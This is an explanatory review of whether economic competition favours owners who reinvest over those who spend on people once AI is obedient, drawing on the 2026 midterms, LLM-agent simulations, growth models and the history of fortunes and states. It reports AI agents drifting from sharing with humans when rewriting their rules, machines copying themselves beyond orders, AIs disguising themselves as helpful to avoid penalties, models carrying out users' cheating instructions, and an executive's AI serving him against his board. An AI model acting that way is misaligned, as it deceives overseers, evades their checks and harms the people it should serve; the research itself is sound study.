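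The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a more direct example of AI money in politics. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news report, compares two rival funding groups. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light regulation. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, which is partly funded by Anthropic, wants stricter rules. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that its spending was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

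The two groups took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost. In Tullock's model with proportional returns, the side with $15 million would lose about one time in three, so a single upset is weak evidence about $q$.

Larger sums also failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Money probably achieves less against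 an opinion so widely held than on a question few voters have thought about.

UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where the group thought spending did more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee the candidate's loyalty. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

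Money may work better for blocking laws than for passing them. A federal bill has to get through the House and the Senate and escape a veto, so an opponent needs to stop it at only one of these steps. A reinvestor who wanted to keep his fortune untaxed would have this advantage, and so would the spender if somebody proposed a law to take hers.

None of these donors was ten thousand times as rich as their opponents. Both AI groups had rich backers, and all the sums were tiny compared with the donors' fortunes. Voters also had power that didn't depend on wealth.

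### Who upholds the property

If her property rights were secure, the spender might not need influence, because she could lose every political contest and still keep her hospital, her orchestra and her 10 meters of beach. Her small share also gives her some protection, because seizing all of it would increase the reinvestor's fortune by only one part in ten thousand.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody should count on such rights, because property always depends on someone's power to enforce it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were stronger and took their gold. Much of the post concerns AIs that disobey, but one of its examples applies even if AIs obey. A chief executive whose AI served him personally would be unlikely to step down just because his board had the legal right to dismiss him.

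Alexander replied in the comments that if developers solve alignment, their AIs will probably follow published rules that include respect for national law. A chief executive who wanted a private army of machines would have to replace his alignment researchers with people both loyal and extremely skilled, and hide the change from the rest of the company and the government. He added that money could keep its value partly because the people in charge are already wealthy and want to preserve the system that made them rich. Another commenter answered that an entire company might turn its AI against everyone else, without any internal conspiracy. A third observed that new elites have often used a change in technology to push out old ones.

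Trammell and Patel think real power comes from being necessary for production or being able to destroy. The spender would lose the first kind under full automation, since the reinvestor's factories would run without hers. The second kind could spread more widely, because AI may let more people build terrible weapons. They hope societies can find a milder form of this destructive power, enough to give ordinary people a say in the laws but not enough to devastate the world.

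The law could also limit what wealth can buy. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, criticizes a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and leave behind a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. The wealthy gain control in that scenario by trading claims on space for assets on Earth, and the post objects that nothing forces a society to allow this trade. Rich people already can't simply buy votes, because selling them is illegal. Similar bans could reserve some land, or some seats on a hospital's board, for people who would otherwise be outbid. Legislators would have to pass these bans while owners like the reinvestor were still too weak to block them.

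## Simulations and experiments with AI agents that expand or share

Human-centered owners might also defend themselves without waiting for legislation, by refusing to trade with owners who only reinvest. The spender and the reinvestor each earned 10 percent a year whatever the other did. But if neither could produce anything without the other's goods, the spender could slow the reinvestor's growth by refusing to trade with him. In *Interactive Alignment*, the Princeton economist Sylvain Chassang tests this defense in a simulated economy of AI agents.

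### The farming game

The economy has 50 barley farms and 50 hops farms, each run by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each agent's instructions are a constitution of at most ten short principles. In each round, the agent chooses one of two seeds to plant. The program then pairs every barley farm with a random hops farm, and each agent sees the promises in its partner's constitution before accepting or rejecting the trade. The two farms brew beer only if both agents accept. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

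Forty farms die every round, and new ones replace them. An agent's chance of winning a new farm is proportional to the beer it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution. Each round, about a quarter of the agents also write one principle from scratch, using only their latest results, and then all of them edit their whole list of principles to include what they have learned.

Chassang ran the game for 100 rounds, ten times for each of four constitutions, and all 100 farms started each run with the same constitution. Altruists give humans at least half of their beer and trade with anyone. Enforcers give as much but reject partners who don't promise humans at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers also reject partners who aren't selective or who don't require their own partners to be selective, "including a rule like this one." Pragmatic enforcers apply all these restrictions only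 if humans received more than 40 percent of the beer in the last round. Otherwise they accept any partner who gives humans something. They give half when their partner promises to share and 30 percent when it doesn't.

### Why sharing loses, and how refusing to trade helps

Among altruists who give away half of their beer, an agent that gives nothing invests twice as much as its neighbors and wins new farms twice as often. After allowing for deaths, its type gains 40 percent on the altruists each round. The reinvestor gained a little under 5 percent a year on the spender, so one round of the game has about the same effect as seven years of competition between those two. Chassang chose the high death rate to speed up evolution and make the simulations cheaper.

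Enforcers stop selfish agents by refusing to trade with them. But an agent that gives half and never checks its partners does just as well as the enforcers around it, because everyone it meets shares. Checking can therefore die out, and selfish agents can then spread. A rule against partners who don't check has the same weakness, because agents lose nothing by no longer applying it. Norm enforcers solve this with a rule that refers to itself, so any weakening of the constitution breaks the rule. An agent that deviates alone then finds no one to trade with.

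This protection has a limit. Suppose norm enforcers give away a fraction $s$ of their beer, and selfish agents run a fraction $u$ of the farms. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so each invests $(1-s)(1-u)$ on average. Selfish agents can trade only with other selfish agents, so each invests $u$. The two types grow equally fast when

$$u = \frac{1-s}{2-s},$$

which is one third if norm enforcers give away half. Below a third, selfish agents die out. Above a third, they take over.

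Agents that keep rewriting their constitutions produce selfish newcomers, and sooner or later these will hold more than a third of the farms by chance. To recover, norm enforcers would have to grow from almost none of the farms to two thirds. Chassang calculates how often each type would control the economy if rewriting were rare and equally likely in both directions. With ten farms, norm enforcers that give away half would be in control about 0.2% of the time. This share shrinks toward zero as the number of farms grows.

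In theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap. While they are a minority, they trade with everyone and give nothing, so they grow as fast as selfish agents. They refuse selfish partners only when they run at least half of the farms. If they mean to give half eventually, they start giving only when they run at least two thirds. Chassang proves that, if rewriting is rare, an economy of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half of its time with every farm pragmatic and sharing.

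### What happened in the simulations

The table shows totals for 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Starting constitution | Successful trades | Beer produced | Beer given to humans | Humans' share of beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 99% | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 92% | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 76% | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 77% | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

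Sharing declined in all four cases. Altruists' giving fell quickly. Enforcers and norm enforcers kept giving for longer, though the norm enforcers' giving fell more steeply once selfish agents had become established. Between rounds 80 and 100, humans received only about 6 percent of the beer in each of these three cases. Pragmatic enforcers gave a larger share throughout, though this also fell over time. Agents weakened their promise to humans, added conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about seeds and growth, but few simply deleted it.

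Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades that the economy produced less. Farms were still rejecting many partners at the end, when there was little sharing left to protect. The extra beer from pragmatic enforcers is probably not due to chance, but with ten runs per constitution the evidence is only moderate. A repeat with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking. Single runs with gpt-5-mini also put pragmatic enforcers first, though in one version norm enforcers gave humans less than enforcers did.

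### If the constitution belongs to an owner

If each constitution were an owner's fixed instruction, which an obedient AI could not rewrite, the decline in these simulations would never start. All the farms begin with the same constitution, and nothing would make them differ.

Real owners already differ, so the outcome depends on how much of the economy each group holds at the start. If spenders gave away half and refused to trade with reinvestors, they would win as long as reinvestors held less than a third of the farms. If they gave away only a tenth, they would win against reinvestors holding up to 47 percent. Spenders who held no more farms than reinvestors would lose in either case, and both groups would miss out on trade in the meantime. Refusing to trade is therefore another defense that works only if human-centered owners start early.

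Owners and their heirs can still change their instructions. When AI agents rewrite instructions, Chassang expects the changes to favor selfishness, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Human owners, however, could become more or less selfish.

The defense also relies on two features of the game that an automated economy may lack. In the game, barley farmers can't make beer without hops, but a reinvestor who owned both kinds of farm wouldn't need a partner. Chassang acknowledges that agents can't discipline each other if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. Large owners could easily reach that point if robots built and ran the next robot factory. Agents in the game also know what their partners' constitutions promise, whereas a reinvestor could publish a generous instruction and privately give his AI a different one. Chassang suggests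 judging partners by what they do instead.

Pragmatic enforcement resembles the plan to save now and spend later, but with a clearer signal for when to start spending. Under the theoretical version, an owner would give nothing to her hospital until owners like her controlled at least two thirds of the economy. The version in the simulations gave 30 percent even to humans whose other supplier was selfish, so people did not have to wait for sharing owners to reach a majority. States that impose sanctions use a similar defense, though they can also punish companies that trade with the target.

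### Machines that copy themselves a little too much

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that secret instructions are harder to police than open ones, using a model in which humans never lose control of the economy. Firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. Each machine's software contains a number $h$. The machine uses its first $h$ units of output to make copies of itself and the rest to make goods for people. A machine with $h = 1$ exactly replaces itself, which leaves people with as much as the economy can sustain. Copying errors occasionally produce a machine with a slightly higher $h$.

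If buyers can read the software, market prices can contain machines that make too many copies of themselves. Firms pay nothing for these machines and give them less electricity, so the machines die out.

If buyers see only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine made, this protection fails, however small the errors are. Suppose the errors range from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, with larger errors steadily rarer. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1.1, and firms could scrap every copy from a machine with a higher reading. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies would exceed that limit only about once in 200 times, so its line would still grow by about half a percent per generation. Ely and Szentes prove that some machine that makes slightly more copies than normal can always invade the efficient economy in this way. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines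 and people consume nothing.

The proof relies on errors becoming vanishingly rare near the limit. If all errors between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ were equally likely, firms would catch the same machine one time in twenty, and its line would shrink.

If AI is obedient, machines won't copy themselves against orders, but an owner could still order extra copies. In this economy, he would gain nothing by doing so. At the efficient point, an extra machine produces just enough to replace itself, and all the income goes to whoever owns the fixed supply of electricity. An owner who kept reinvesting in machines would run out of money to power them, so he would do better to buy power plants. The catastrophe in the model comes from machines that deviate without orders, and the model gives no reason to expect a similar catastrophe from owners whose AIs obey.

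### When self-repair pays better than service

Even a growth maximizer may serve people for as long as he needs their help. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the finance professor Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao show how this could work for AIs. They model families of AI copies that share software and equipment, so a single failure can hit a whole family at once. Humans then help restore copies, preferably those that have been useful to them. Each copy either puts all its resources into multiplying or spends a fraction $c$ of them on serving humans. Service slows growth in normal times but helps the family recover from failures. Selection favors the mix of these two strategies with the highest expected logarithm of growth, which is also what investors maximize when they follow the Kelly rule.

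If humans always recognize the useful copies, and a failure strikes with probability $p$ in each generation of AIs, selection favors a family in which the fraction that serves humans is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $h_H$ measures how much humans can restore after a failure, and $h_A$ how much the family can restore by itself. With a 2 percent chance of failure and a service cost of 10 percent, a fifth of the copies serve humans if the family can't repair itself at all. None do once its own capacity reaches about a fifth of the humans'. Accuracy matters as much as dependence. With the same numbers, if humans pick out the useful copies with less than about 86 percent accuracy, selection favors no service, even in a family that depends on them completely.

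Lo and Zhao also let a family spend resources on its own repair equipment. Suppose humans judge copies with 95 percent accuracy and can restore one copy for each copy they help. Each unit spent on service then brings back nine extra units after a failure. If a unit spent on equipment brings back a little less than nine, the family insures itself only by serving humans. If it brings back a little more, the family stops serving them. Service can also end without better equipment, because a growing AI population spreads a fixed amount of human help over more copies.

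Lo and Zhao call a copy aligned when it serves humans, whether or not anyone ordered it to, which is different from intent alignment. If each family's behavior represents an owner's instruction, the model suggests that a reinvestor might fund a hospital because his factories need healthy workers or because he expects the public to rescue him after a crash. His AI would stop funding it as soon as machines were cheaper than the workers and private reserves were cheaper than relying on a rescue. The spender would keep paying because she cares about the patients.

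The comparison is loose, because a government might rescue a large company that had done little for people, only to keep its collapse from hurting everyone else. Lo and Zhao also describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

Another of their results bears on refusing to trade with selfish owners. Humans who restrict AIs that don't serve them will sometimes penalize one that does by mistake, while an AI that puts enough resources into looking helpful avoids the penalty. In their example, humans misjudge one AI in ten, serving humans slows an AI's growth by 10 percent, and a convincing disguise slows it by 15 percent. AIs that serve humans then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an AI's growth. Openly selfish AIs grow fastest if the penalty is lighter, and disguised ones do if it is heavier. A boycott of every owner suspected of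 selfishness could similarly reward good disguises.

### What people tell their AIs to do

These models take instructions as given, but people instruct machines to act differently than they would act themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people tasks that rewarded cheating. In one, participants could profit by reporting a higher die roll than the one they saw. Some reported the roll themselves, while others had an AI report it and set its goal by choosing how far it should favor profit over honesty.

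Köbis and colleagues found that people requested more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do. According to Disabled World, the research covered 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, and 95 percent of people were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they set a goal for the machine. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

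The AI agents mostly followed unethical instructions. The working-paper version, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), reports that they were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical ones. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than today's leading models, so current compliance rates could be higher or lower.

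The result suggests that an owner who orders an AI to maximize profit can get conduct she would refuse to carry out herself. The spender might tell her AI to earn as much as possible for the hospital, then find that it had cheated the hospital's suppliers. The result also suggests that owners may behave more alike than their values would predict, which would weaken selection between them. But the experiments measured honesty in short tasks with no rivals, so they don't show whether owners who set profit goals would grow richer than owners who set honest ones. They might not if cheating drove away their trading partners.

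Refusing to share is different from being dishonest, and the evidence on sharing is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which one person decided how much money to give another. People who could delegate the decision tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell. The paper's own experiment, as its title indicates, found the opposite for artificial agents in a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But contributors in that game also protect themselves, whereas the spender gets nothing back from most of her hospital's patients.

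## Evidence from fortunes, foundations and firms

Rich people differ in how much they spend and reinvest. If selection favors reinvestors, records of fortunes should show their wealth growing faster than everyone else's. Fortunes do grow at very different rates, and the differences can last for years, but there is little sign that the habit of reinvesting continues after the person who had it dies.

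### Whether the rich save more

People save more than usual in a good year, so a survey of a single year exaggerates how thrifty the rich are. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) therefore estimated each household's long-run income from its education, its earnings in other years and its consumption. In three American surveys, the lowest-income fifth of households saved nothing, while the top fifth saved more than a quarter of their income.

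Patience alone does not explain this. In a simulation by Dynan and colleagues, patient households, with a discount rate of 2 percent, save 12.5 percent of their income while young, and those with a rate of 5 percent save 5.4 percent. But the patient households also run down their savings faster in old age, and the surveys found little sign that old people run down their savings at all. Fear of medical bills and the wish to leave money to heirs fit the data better.

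Estimates from American tax records, which reach higher up the scale, put saving at about 3 percent of income for the bottom 90 percent of families by wealth and 20 to 25 percent for the top 1 percent. But these estimates follow wealth ranks instead of individual families. If a founder's company soars in value and she enters the top 1 percent, much of her gain counts as saving by that group. Van Langenhove argues that ignoring such moves biases the results.

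Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, used Norwegian tax records, which list everyone's assets, to follow households from 2005 to 2015. If rises in asset prices are left out, nearly all households with positive wealth saved about 7 percent of their income, however rich they were. If those rises are counted as both income and saving, the wealthiest 1 percent saved about half of their income. Suppose two people each earn $100,000 and put $10,000 aside, and one of them also owns $1 million of shares that gain 2 percent. The first has saved 10 percent of her income and the second 25 percent, because the $20,000 gain on the shares he kept counts as both income and saving.

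An owner who leaves such gains alone follows the reinvestor's instruction by default. But Fagereng and colleagues think that prices rose mostly because returns fell, in which case the shares would pay no more income than before and could not support a larger hospital. They also calculated what would have happened if every wealth group in Norway had saved at the same rate, not counting price rises as saving. The distribution of wealth would have changed in almost the same way between 1995 and 2015, so differences in saving rates produced almost no selection in that period.

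American data point the other way. In *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025) compared wealth, including pensions and Social Security, with lifetime earnings for households aged 48 to 62. Wealth was about a quarter of lifetime earnings for the lower 60 percent of earners and slightly more than lifetime earnings for the top 2 percent. Excluding unrealized price gains, the top 2 percent's ratio was 71 percent, still twice that of households just below the top tenth.

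Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers define "rich". Fagereng and colleagues ranked households by wealth, which puts retired founders and young heirs at the top. Llanes and colleagues ranked them by lifetime earnings, which picks out people who earned a lot themselves. When Fagereng and colleagues also sorted households by age, the richest people between 30 and 59 did save more of their income. Among people in their twenties, saving fell sharply at the very top, which Llanes and colleagues attribute to heirs. People building a fortune save more than people who have just inherited one, so Lewontin's third condition, that offspring resemble their parents, is the least well met of the three for fortunes.

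Bach, Calvet and Sodini found that people's saving rates vary widely, with a yearly standard deviation close to 60 percent, though some of this variation must come from one-off events, such as buying a car or selling a business. They also found that people with less wealth save more relative to what they own, because they save out of their wages. A fortune's growth depends on saving relative to wealth, so wages help small fortunes keep up with large ones, and full automation could remove that help.

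### Whether the rich earn more

Differences in returns are larger than differences in thrift. Tax records, again from Norway, show that people at the 90th percentile of wealth earn annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. The gaps persist from year to year because some people take more risk, some have more money to manage, and some know more about investing. These figures compare well-off people with poor ones, so they are of little use for comparing two billionaires.

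University endowments are a better guide to the returns on large sums. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American endowments earned the highest returns. After inflation and costs, he estimated returns of about 6 percent a year for endowments below $100 million and about 10 percent for those of Harvard, Yale and Princeton. At those rates, a rich university could spend 5 percent of its endowment every year, and the endowment would still grow as fast as that of a small college that spent 1 percent. This kind of selection favors owners who are already rich, whether or not they are thrifty.

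### What became of large fortunes

*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, by Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, compares the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, with the 2014 list. It finds that only 69 of the original 400, or their descendants, were still there. On average, about 5 percent of the remaining names disappeared each year. Even the wealth of the 69 had grown far more slowly than a passive investment in stocks and bonds, according to the Washington Examiner's *Piketty's erroneous data*. McBride's *Thomas Piketty's False Depiction of Wealth in America* finds similar turnover, with 327 of the 400 people on the 1987 list later dropping off.

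A family can leave the list without losing money, because the amount needed to stay on it keeps rising. Ten heirs who divide a fortune may also all fall below the cutoff while together owning more than the founder did. The figure of 5 percent a year is therefore an upper estimate of how often large fortunes stop growing quickly. Zheng (2021) points out that studies of such lists cannot observe people who have dropped off, so he tracks the wealth of every household after its first appearance.

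Turnover is also compatible with rising inequality. As Conversable Economist's *Causes of Wealth Inequality* (2015) notes, Arnott and colleagues accept that wealth has become more concentrated but attribute this to rising asset prices and very high incomes rather than to dynasties. They estimate that about half of the wealth at the top is self-made. Fix (2023) gives a reason not to rely on future turnover, finding that the richest Americans change places less when inequality is higher.

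The Vanderbilts are the best-known case of a lost fortune. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money in ships and railroads, was the richest man in the world when he died in 1877. Less than fifty years later, one of his direct descendants died penniless, according to the family history *Fortune's Children* (Vanderbilt). In a review of a book by the investors Victor Haghani and James White, Richland Library (2023) cites a calculation that each descendant alive today would have more than $5 billion if the heirs had owned a broad range of American companies, paid their taxes and spent 2 percent of their wealth a year, even though the family grew faster than most.

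Haghani and White (2025), in *The Missing Billionaires*, calculate that fortunes of that period could have produced tens of thousands of billionaire heirs by now, but they can't find one on any current list. White told Entrepreneur that the families had held too few kinds of investment, paid high fees, and taken too much risk for people who would not cut their spending when markets fell. An obedient AI could prevent these mistakes.

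Even the sensible Vanderbilts in this calculation, who spent 2 percent a year, would have fallen behind a family that reinvested everything. If both had started with the same fortune in 1877 and earned the same return, the family that spent nothing would have been about 18 times as rich by 2023. This effect is not visible in the Vanderbilts' actual history because poor investment wiped out the fortune long before spending 2 percent a year could make much difference.

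### Devices that bind heirs

Rich families have long tried to stop their heirs from spending the family fortune. Under an old form of ownership called the fee tail, an heir could live on an estate's income but could not sell the land. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. Families now use trusts, in which a trustee manages the money under terms the founder wrote.

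The merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in London in 1797, came close to ordering his heirs to reinvest everything. He left more than £600,000 to accumulate untouched for as long as any of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living survived. Alarmed, Parliament limited such accumulation by law in 1800, but it left his will alone. His family fought over the will for decades, and by the time the last of those descendants died in 1856, lawyers' fees and bad management had consumed most of the growth. Obedient AI could have managed the money well, but it could not have prevented the lawsuits.

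English and American law also limited how long a private trust could last, usually to the lifetimes of people alive when it began plus 21 years. South Dakota abolished its limit in 1983. Many other states have since done the same or allowed trusts to last for centuries, partly to attract business from families who wanted to avoid taxes on passing wealth to grandchildren. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that about $100 billion had moved to such states by 2003. The oldest of these trusts are little more than forty years old, so it is too early to know whether they keep growing for longer than family fortunes did without them. Many let trustees pay money to the heirs, and a trust that pays out generously grows no faster than the fortune of an heir who spends.

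The Ford Foundation has lasted since 1936, but Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from its board in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that paid for it. Charities can also bind themselves to spend rather than save. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend about $200 billion and close by the end of 2045. If large foundations often close, selection will favor those that stay open. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts that commit themselves to spending slowly. These can still have human purposes. For example, selection for slow spending would favor a hospital's endowment over a fund that buys medicine today.

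### What markets select in firms

Alchian and Friedman expected competition to remove firms that don't make profits. In 2008, the economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson tested whether it also removes inefficient ones. They studied American factories that made simple products such as concrete, bread and plywood, for which they could measure physical output separately from price. They found that markets selected for profit, which depended on demand as well as efficiency. Efficient factories tended to charge less, so their sales understated their efficiency. Some inefficient factories survived because they had loyal customers, and differences in demand affected which factories closed more than differences in efficiency did.

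Size gives established firms limited protection. Trammell and Patel observe that a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, largely by taking customers from established ones.

Competition favors profitable firms, whatever their owners do with the profits. In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune, mainly shares in his company, to a trust that ran a school for orphans. The trust still controls the company and is worth more than $10 billion. Customers buy the chocolate whether the profits go to a school or to private shareholders. A firm that pursues its mission by accepting higher costs is more vulnerable. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified as a socially responsible business. In 2017, investors pressed it to cut costs, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company gave up its certification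 later that year.

These are only two cases, and Hershey's school is well known partly because its money lasted. Still, they fit the earlier distinction between an owner who employs people where machines would be cheaper and one who supports people out of profits. Hershey's trust could lose share to an owner who reinvested everything, but supporting a school would not let a rival chocolate maker drive it out of business.

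### Whether a few people who never have enough are sufficient

Large fortunes may turn over because rich people eventually have enough, or because something stops them from accumulating more. Imas, Trammell and Patel argued about this in their June 2026 conversation. Imas thinks that tycoons want admiration and so end up building libraries, and cited Rousseau and Augustine on the desire for status. Patel answered that tycoons built libraries because they were going to die.

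Imas granted that the argument would be right about anyone who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but said that preferences don't usually work that way. But Patel's argument needs only a few such people, and Trammell thinks there have always been some, but that their heirs or foundations spent the money. As a living example, Patel pointed to Elon Musk, by far the world's richest person, who talks about building machines on the Moon to launch cargo into space.

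Trammell also clarified that selection would remove people who are easily satisfied, but not people with a taste for human company. Two equally rich people, one who insists on a human therapist and one who is happy with an AI, will save about the same amount if extra capital loses its appeal equally fast for both, so neither will displace the other. A person who wants to explore the universe or expand his mind to the size of a galaxy never has enough capital, so he will save more than either of them. Imas thought that ordinary evolution might even strengthen the taste for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Trammell replied that slower reproduction might not matter much for people who could live forever.

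Evidence from recent giving supports both sides. Fortune reported in June 2026 that MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, had given a third of the $19.2 billion in very large American gifts made the previous year. Musk commented that her giving, "sadly," made the world worse. A leader of the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give away most of their wealth, said that billionaires' children were urging their parents to give faster. Wealth left at death is harder to interpret. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of it is money people had kept in case they lived longer. That saving does not reflect an endless desire for wealth, but the estimate describes people in general, and Patel's argument depends on a few exceptional ones.

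### Which brakes AI could weaken

Death matters most if the habit of reinvesting usually dies with the owner. In the earlier calculation with a 10 percent return, reinvestors who kept the habit for a century on average ended up with about 78 percent of all wealth. If their fortunes pass to spenders after 50 years on average, their share settles at 56 percent, and after 25 years at about 12 percent. Medicine that lengthened lives would therefore remove a strong limit on their share, and so would an AI that kept following the founder's orders after the founder died. Faster growth also weakens this limit, even if lifespans don't change. At a return of 30 percent, reinvestors who hold their fortunes for 25 years end up with about 65 percent.

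A longer life would not lead every rich person to keep reinvesting. People who save for old age will spend the money if they live that long, and people who have put off being generous may eventually give money away.

Among the things that keep fortunes from growing, poor investment is the one AI would reduce most. Avoiding the Vanderbilts' mistakes doesn't take genius, and index funds already prevent some of them. Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they could have bought a share of the whole economy a century ago. Buying such a share is harder while fast-growing companies stay private, but an AI adviser would at least keep heirs from losing what they had.

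New founders have also kept old fortunes from dominating, because founders and early employees own much of a young company while it grows fastest. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are machines that investors own. The change would help established fortunes equally, whether their owners were human-centered or reinvestors.

Heirs who prefer to spend would still slow a fortune's growth unless the law let the AI ignore them. Owners can also lose control of money for reasons unrelated to age or competence. Jeff Bezos was alive and Amazon had been one of the best investments in history when he and MacKenzie Scott divorced in 2019. She received about 4 percent of Amazon and has since given away $26 billion.

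## Evidence from war and rivalry between states

Rich families and firms compete under laws that keep the winners from seizing what the losers own, but for most of history no such law protected states. If competition removes owners who spend on people, the effect should be easiest to see among states.

A government divides its country's output among consumption, investment, and military power. Arms compete with investment in the short run, because a tank adds nothing to next year's output, but a larger economy can later fund more arms. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and each spends 2 percent of output on its army. If the one that invests more becomes nine times as rich as the other, the poorer country has to spend 18 percent of its output to match the richer one's military spending. If the gap grows to twenty-five times, it has to spend half.

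### How war made states

The best-known account of selection among states is the sociologist Charles Tilly's, called the bellicist theory. "War made the state, and the state made war," he wrote. As armies became more expensive after about 1500, European rulers had to collect more taxes to survive, which required officials who answered to the center instead of to local nobles. States that managed this won land and taxed it to fight again, while those that lost land became easier targets. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) reports Tilly's estimate that Europe had about 200 independent units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

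Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that the same pressure makes the surviving states alike. No authority above states protects them, so those that don't copy successful rivals fall behind. Peter the Great, for example, westernized his army after fighting the Swedes, which helped Russia conquer Livonia. Only Tilly's process is selection in the strict sense, because his weak states disappear, while Waltz's states change their own behavior. Waltz also explained that no single empire took over Europe because weaker states could arm themselves or form alliances against the strongest.

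*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) tests whether money decided wars by comparing the outcomes of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 with the tax revenues of the two sides. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger advantage in revenue didn't help. After 1650, it won more often than its opponent, and its chances improved as the gap widened. By then, states needed cash for fortresses that could withstand cannon and for permanent armies and navies. The evidence for a change around 1650 is weaker than this contrast suggests, because the statistical comparison included only 38 of the earlier battles, against 215 later ones, and the increase in the estimated effect of money was well within the margin of error.

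Gennaioli and Voth argue that once money decides who wins wars, rulers of united countries build tax systems, while rulers of divided ones do better to give up. In England, yearly taxes per person rose from a day and a half of an urban worker's wages in 1500 to fifteen and a half days by 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire they fell slightly. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780, and by 1795 its neighbors had divided up the whole country. Conquest also helped fund further conquest. Frederick the Great of Prussia covered between a third and a half of his costs in the Seven Years' War with money from territories he occupied.

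These winners were hardly human-centered. Governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on the military. But the amount of money they could raise distinguished the winners from the losers. The evidence doesn't show that a state that raised as much money but spent less of it on war would have disappeared.

### Small and weak states that lasted

Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped every European state between 1100 and 1790 and found that the typical state became smaller and that large states were more likely to disappear than small ones. Abramson attributes this pattern to trade and the growth of cities, which allowed some regions to stay politically fragmented.

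Cederman and colleagues object that he didn't link the borders to records of war. They did so for 1490 to 1790 and found that war contributed strongly to the expansion of the great powers, but they found little support for a "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest. The two findings are compatible. If one of ten equal-sized states conquers four neighbors and each of the other five splits in two, the conqueror holds half of the land, but there are now eleven states and the typical state is half its old size. Small states can remain numerous while their combined share shrinks, as the spender's share does in the earlier example.

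Rulers may also have agreed to limit competition. *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) describes fixed borders as working like a cartel. Rulers who recognize each other's territory don't have to compete for the same taxpayers, so each can keep taxes high. Such a cartel protects weak rulers as well as strong ones, whatever they do with the revenue.

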